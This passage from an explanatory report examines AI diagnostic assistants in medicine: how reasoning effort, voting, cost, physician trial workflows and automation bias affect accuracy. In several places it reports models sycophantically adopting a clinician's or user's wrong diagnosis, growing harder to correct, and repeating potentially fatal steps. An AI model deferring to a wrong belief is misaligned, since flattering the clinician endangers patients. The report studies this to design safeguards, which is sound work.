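| Low | 81.6 | 77.2 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 82.5 | 79.8 | 2.8 |
| High | 82.5 | 80.8 | 1.7 |

The first row comes from a separate chat version of GPT-5, so it isn't directly comparable with the other four, which come from one model at different settings. Within that model, the loss still shrank clearly, from 5.5 to 1.7 points. The misled model at high effort was also more accurate than the unaided model at minimal effort. The recovery fraction measured from minimal effort is about 2, because longer reasoning makes the model more accurate overall as well as harder to mislead.

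Qwen3-80B showed the same pattern, losing 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 points with it, though these are also separately trained versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no trend. It lost 3.2 points with extended thinking off, and 4.9, 1.6 and 2.9 points with thinking budgets of 1,024, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either of its settings, so longer reasoning had little room to improve its results.

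Lopez and colleagues found no consistent link across model families between reasoning and whether models repeated harmful steps. GPT-5's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 4.5 to 6.5 points in its reasoning settings, compared with 15.5 points in the chat version. Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5 repeated seven of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 answers.

A model can also use the extra reasoning to justify what the user believes. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) examined questions on which models had at first been uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the user's wrong belief in 56.1% of these cases and ByteDance's Doubao in 39.8%, and both rates were lower with reasoning off. A difficult diagnosis is more like these uncertain questions than ones a model can answer easily. Longer reasoning may also make a model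 harder to correct, as happened with the reasoning versions of GPT-5 when a clinician argued for the right diagnosis.

Combining longer reasoning with voting helps less than one might expect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected eight answers to each of 1,171 maths, science and general-knowledge problems from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched on and off. Nothing else changed, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-5's chat and reasoning versions. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. Correct answers are then less likely to outnumber them in a vote.

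With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the models' answers were correct was also 2.7 times smaller. Across a wider group of models, voting on one set of maths problems raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The gains were equal relative to each group's room for improvement. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

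### The price of extra computation

Providers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Lopez and colleagues recorded the prices on 30 January 2026. The table applies them to an invented consultation with 3,000 tokens of input and 1,500 tokens of output, without any hidden reasoning:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One run | Five runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
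| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3 | 0.6¢ | 3¢ | 12¢ |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | 1.9¢ | 9¢ | 38¢ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2 / $12 | 2.4¢ | 12¢ | 48¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | 3.2¢ | 16¢ | 63¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | 5.3¢ | 26¢ | $1.05 |

Providers usually bill hidden reasoning as output. If GPT-5 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, one run would cost about 12 cents, slightly more than five runs without reasoning. Voting adds little delay because the runs can happen in parallel, but longer reasoning makes the answer take longer.

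In the researchers' cost analysis, more expensive models were not consistently better or harder to mislead. GPT-4o was in the middle of the price range and lost the most accuracy when misled. Gemini 3 Flash offered high accuracy for the least money, and all four Gemini configurations lost less than three points. But the analysis compares the average price per million tokens, not the cost of a consultation. If GPT-5 wrote ten times as much in the invented consultation, that average would only double, while the cost would rise about eightfold, from 1.9 to 15 cents. The figures are useful for choosing between models, but they understate the extra cost of a higher reasoning setting.

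If a hospital can pay for five runs of a model on each case, the cheapest way to improve them is to leave the clinician's hypothesis out of the prompt. Five blind runs cost the same as five runs prompted with "I think this is a heart attack, agree?" The blind runs can still share errors, but those errors won't come from the clinician's hypothesis.

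## What the safeguards cost in clinical work

Leaving the clinician's hypothesis out of the prompt takes no extra computation, but the clinician has to record the hypothesis somewhere else, read an answer that may disagree with it, and decide what to do about any difference. The best measurements of this extra work come from the trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared consulting the AI before forming an opinion with consulting it afterwards.

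### Seventy physicians and six cases

Between December 16, 2024 and January 24, 2025, the team enrolled 70 US physicians: 39 residents, who were still training in a specialty, and 31 attendings, who had finished. Nearly all practised internal medicine. They joined one-hour online sessions in groups of up to five, watched a facilitator demonstrate the procedure, and then completed as many of six written cases as they could. The cases described real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training.

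The researchers customized GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions, without training it further. They randomized whole sessions to one of two workflows. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted in each case, read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system together, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The researchers also used this arm's first answers as the comparison for work without AI.

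Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. Fifteen points were for the differential and the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A score of 75% is therefore the share of available points earned, not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

| Answers from | Average score (%) | Gain over ordinary resources, in points (95% interval) |
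|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75 | – |
| Physicians, AI second | 82 | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Physicians, AI first | 85 | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87 | – |

The physicians clearly did better with the AI, but they did not outperform the AI alone in either arm. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.) The three-point difference between the arms was not statistically significant. The team had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a real three-point difference.

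The AI-first arm scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the four rubric points for the final diagnosis and next steps, a difference of about a third of one rubric point. This difference was significant, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test treated every case as independent even though each physician contributed about four cases and the researchers had randomized by session.

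The AI helped most where physicians had done worst. In the AI-second arm, the number of cases with full marks on those four points rose from 61 to 88 out of 146 after the AI's input. Eight cases went from zero to full marks and account for nearly a third of all the points gained. A model that defers to the clinician might not correct cases like these eight.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had earlier tested ordinary access to GPT-4 on the same cases with the same scoring, and found no significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. Everett and colleagues credit the better result in their trial to the collaborative design, but no arm of that trial used plain GPT-4, so this is a guess. Only 8% of their participants had never used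 generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A facilitator had also just shown them how to paste in the whole case, which may have helped more than any of the standing instructions.

### The arm the trial lacked

Neither workflow had the physician and the AI both commit to an answer before seeing the other's:

| | Physician answers after reading the AI | Physician answers before reading the AI |
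|---|---|---|
| AI sees only the case | AI-first arm | Not tested |
| AI also sees the physician's answer | Impossible, because no answer exists yet | AI-second arm |

The untested combination matters because the AI-first arm's better final decisions have at least two plausible explanations. The AI may have given worse help in the other arm because it had read the physicians' answers, and its supposedly independent analysis did repeat many of them. In that case, the remedy is to hide the physician's answer from the AI. Alternatively, the physicians in that arm may have become attached to what they had already written. Physicians should then read the AI's answer first, and hiding their answers from the AI would help little.

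A trial could tell these apart by randomizing whether the AI receives the answer the physician has already recorded. If the software randomized each case separately, without showing the physician the assignment, each physician would serve as their own comparison, which would remove much of the noise.

Even so, the trial would have to be large. Everett and colleagues estimated that 225 cases would give a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 11 times as many, or 2,500 cases, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. If each physician completed as many cases as in this trial, that would require nearly 700 physicians, although the per-case design would reduce the number. Choosing cases that physicians often get wrong would reduce it further. GPT-4's successors could probably solve most of the six cases used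 here, so a new trial would also need cases on which the AI sometimes fails.

### How much longer a consultation takes

Physicians spent 631 seconds per case on average when the AI went first and 688 seconds when it went second. The 57-second difference could be due to chance.

Six physicians, all in the AI-second arm, departed from the procedure at least once. Excluding them raised that arm's average to 723 seconds and widened the gap to a statistically significant 92 seconds. If the six completed about as many cases as their colleagues, they averaged roughly eight minutes per case, compared with 12 for the rest of the arm. Excluding noncompliant physicians from only one arm makes the comparison less fair, but 723 seconds is probably closer to what the full procedure takes.

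In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not use this procedure, physicians took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 seconds with ordinary resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Answering, consulting the AI and answering again therefore took about two minutes longer than answering once, though the comparison is rough because the two trials involved different people.

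Blinding the AI would add nothing to these times. In the AI-second arm, the physicians had already written their answers, and the software would only have had to withhold them from the AI. A working clinician could also write much less. Physicians in the trial had to give three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, whereas "heart attack, fairly sure, because of the troponin" takes a few seconds to write. But they also received a finished case summary, which somebody in an emergency department would have to write.

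### The risk of reading the AI's answer first

A clinician can keep their hypothesis from the model by consulting the model before forming one. This is also quicker, and it did at least as well in the trial, but it exposes the clinician to the model's mistakes. For example, a clinician who would have suspected a torn aorta in the man with chest pain may never ask for the blood pressure in the second arm after reading the model's confident case for a heart attack.

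Qazi and colleagues measured how far physicians follow wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

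*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies that point to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The planted recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case.

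Physicians with accurate advice available scored 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning scale, and those with flawed advice available scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with accurate advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the three cases with errors, a drop of about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the drop among those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

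The trial doesn't show how often this would happen in a hospital. Its model was wrong in half of its cases, which is far worse than any model a hospital would buy. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A larger American experiment did measure clinicians' unaided accuracy. Bihorac reports that the 457 clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate than this baseline when they saw systematically biased AI predictions about patients with respiratory failure. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on recovered little of the loss.

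Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, so the readers had good reason to trust the rest.

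The trials by Everett and Qazi are consistent with each other. GPT-4 scored 87% on the cases Everett and colleagues used, so physicians who read its answer first usually read a good one. Reading first helps when the model is right, but physicians can't know in advance which cases those are.

### Writing the diagnosis down without sending it

A clinician can avoid both risks by writing down a diagnosis before reading the model's answer and keeping that diagnosis out of the prompt. Writing first gives the clinician an opinion to compare with the AI's, so that any change of mind is visible and needs a reason. Leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt prevents it from influencing the model's answer. For the man with chest pain, the clinician writes "heart attack" on a piece of paper, asks the blind question, and compares the reply with the note. This works with any chatbot and needs no new software.

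The evidence that writing first protects the clinician is weak. Bihorac cites an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the AI-second arm all wrote their answers first, but the AI's input still lowered their score for final decisions in 8% of cases. The AI may have led some of these physicians to abandon a good answer. A written answer can make the clinician notice such a change, but it can't prevent it.

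What the clinician has to write may matter. In a preprint that Bihorac describes, researchers randomized 496 Chinese medical students to different ways of practising on cases and analysed the results of 389. A week after the students lost access to the tools, 24.6% of those who had started with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had practised without AI. This is weak evidence, because the study tested learning on only one case and many students were missing from the analysis. But it suggests that software should ask the clinician a harder question than which disease they suspect, such as which finding that diagnosis doesn't explain.

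Clinicians can also get help judging the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with planted errors, in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other models' judgements. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the ratings require running three more models on every case. Those models would also need to be blind to the clinician's hypothesis, or a wrong answer that agreed with the clinician might get a green light.

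### Double entry, disagreements and skipped steps

The first burden is extra typing. A clinician who asks "heart attack, agree?" writes everything once, whereas a blind consultation requires entering the findings separately from the hypothesis. Connecting the model to the patient's record removes most of this work but can reveal the hypothesis, because the record contains the referral reason and the problem list. Such connections are becoming common. On December 3, 2026, the company behind OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, offered every US practice a free version that can draw on the patient's chart. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports the company's figure that over 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, already use information from the chart. To keep consultations blind, hospitals using such a tool would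 need to control which parts of the chart reach the model.

Resolving disagreements will probably take clinicians more time than typing. When Everett and colleagues compared a blind model's answers with physicians' lists for the same cases, the model's answer omitted at least one of the physician's three diagnoses in 28 of 29 encounters. If clinicians had to discuss every difference, they would do so in nearly every consultation. Most of these differences don't matter to the patient, so the clinician needs to stop only for those that would change the next test or treatment.

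The clinician also has to justify the outcome. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors. Under that policy, the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. If the model's saved answer lists aortic dissection and the clinician decides against a scan, it would be sensible to explain why in the notes. That takes time, and some clinicians may prefer not to ask a question if they would have to justify departing from the answer. Nobody seems to have measured this drawback of keeping the model's first answer.

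Busy people also skip steps. Six physicians, 14% of the AI-second arm, departed from the procedure even though they had a paid hour, a live demonstration, a facilitator on the call and no patients waiting. Nobody departed from the procedure in the AI-first arm, which had fewer steps. Adherence will surely be worse in an emergency department at two in the morning.

Some physicians also skipped optional steps. After the AI responded, they could discuss the case with it, but 14 of the 43 in the AI-second arm (33%) never typed anything beyond the required input, compared with three of 27 (11%) in the AI-first arm. All 14 still changed something in their answers after reading the response. A safeguard that relies on clinicians questioning the model afterwards would therefore have missed a third of this arm. Software can enforce a blind first answer because it controls what the model receives,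 but it can't make clinicians question that answer.

If the software won't show the model's answer until clinicians enter their own diagnosis, some will type "unknown" or a single letter. In an emergency, they should be able to skip this step without penalty. Skipping it removes their protection against being influenced by the model, but the model can still answer without seeing their diagnosis.

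None of this seems to have discouraged the volunteers. About 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, and 96% in the AI-first arm and 97% in the AI-second arm said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own differential. The AI-second result is slightly worrying, because the AI had been given the volunteer's differential before agreeing with it.

### How many questions are about diagnosis

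Clinicians ask AI about many things other than diagnosis. The largest study of this, published in JAMA in October 2026, covers 952,008 US clinicians who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 13.9% of the questions were about diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions were about treatment and notes that three of the study's authors work for the company.

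If 13.9% holds for all users, they asked roughly 38 million diagnostic questions on a single platform in two and a half years. The burden on each clinician would still be small. A clinician who asks 20 questions in a shift would ask about three on diagnosis, and writing an answer first, at 92 extra seconds each, would add four to five minutes. The safeguards would apply to only some of these questions, because others are general ("which conditions raise troponin?") and involve no suspected diagnosis.

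But the small share also hides a problem that blind consultation can't solve. A question about treatment usually assumes a diagnosis. If the clinician asks which blood thinner to give for a heart attack, removing the diagnosis leaves nothing to answer. The man with the torn aorta may be in more danger from this question than from "agree?", because it doesn't prompt the model to consider the diagnosis. Software could at least ask whether a test has confirmed the heart attack before it answers. For treatments that would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong, it could run a blind differential in the background and show the clinician any dangerous alternative diagnosis.

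Clinicians often ask about fields other than their own, where a second opinion should be most useful and its mistakes hardest to spot. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. The job itself must explain part of that high share, since emergency doctors see heart, lung and brain disease every day. The study measured only use, so it doesn't show whether the answers were right or how often clinicians stated their own view in the question. The company could easily count how often they did.

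### Professional advice and product design

Advice to doctors has begun to shift toward forming their own assessment before they consult an AI. Bihorac reports that Brode recommends this order in a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine and asks developers to build software that gives clinicians the opportunity to follow it. Seugling describes an argument from a paper in the same journal, probably the same review, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's errors add up rather than cancel out.

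A model that defers to a wrong diagnosis can make the clinician more confident in it. Forming an assessment first doesn't prevent this, and may make it more likely, because a clinician who has just written down an opinion can easily paste it into the prompt. The physicians in the AI-second arm followed this advice exactly, and the AI received everything they had written. The advice should also tell clinicians to leave their assessment out of the first question they ask the model.

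Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, suggests a test for hospitals that are buying a diagnostic tool. The seller should give the same case to a physician and the AI, have each record an impression before seeing the other's, and then show what happens when they disagree.

Other designs bring the AI in earlier. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice assistant that offered suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas. Such a tool could prompt the clinician to measure the blood pressure in the other arm while the patient is still in the room, which an AI consulted later can't do. But the clinician has no chance to form an independent view. The assistant also hears the clinician's questions, and a string of questions about heart attacks reveals the clinician's hypothesis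 almost as clearly as stating it.

If a product promises a blind first answer, a hospital can check this by inspecting the exact text the product sends to the model. The hospital can enter the chest-pain case twice, once with "heart attack" in the clinician's field and once with "aortic dissection", and ask the seller for the text of both requests. The two should be identical, including anything added from the chart or from memory. Comparing the model's answers is a poorer test because they can differ by chance even when the model is blind.
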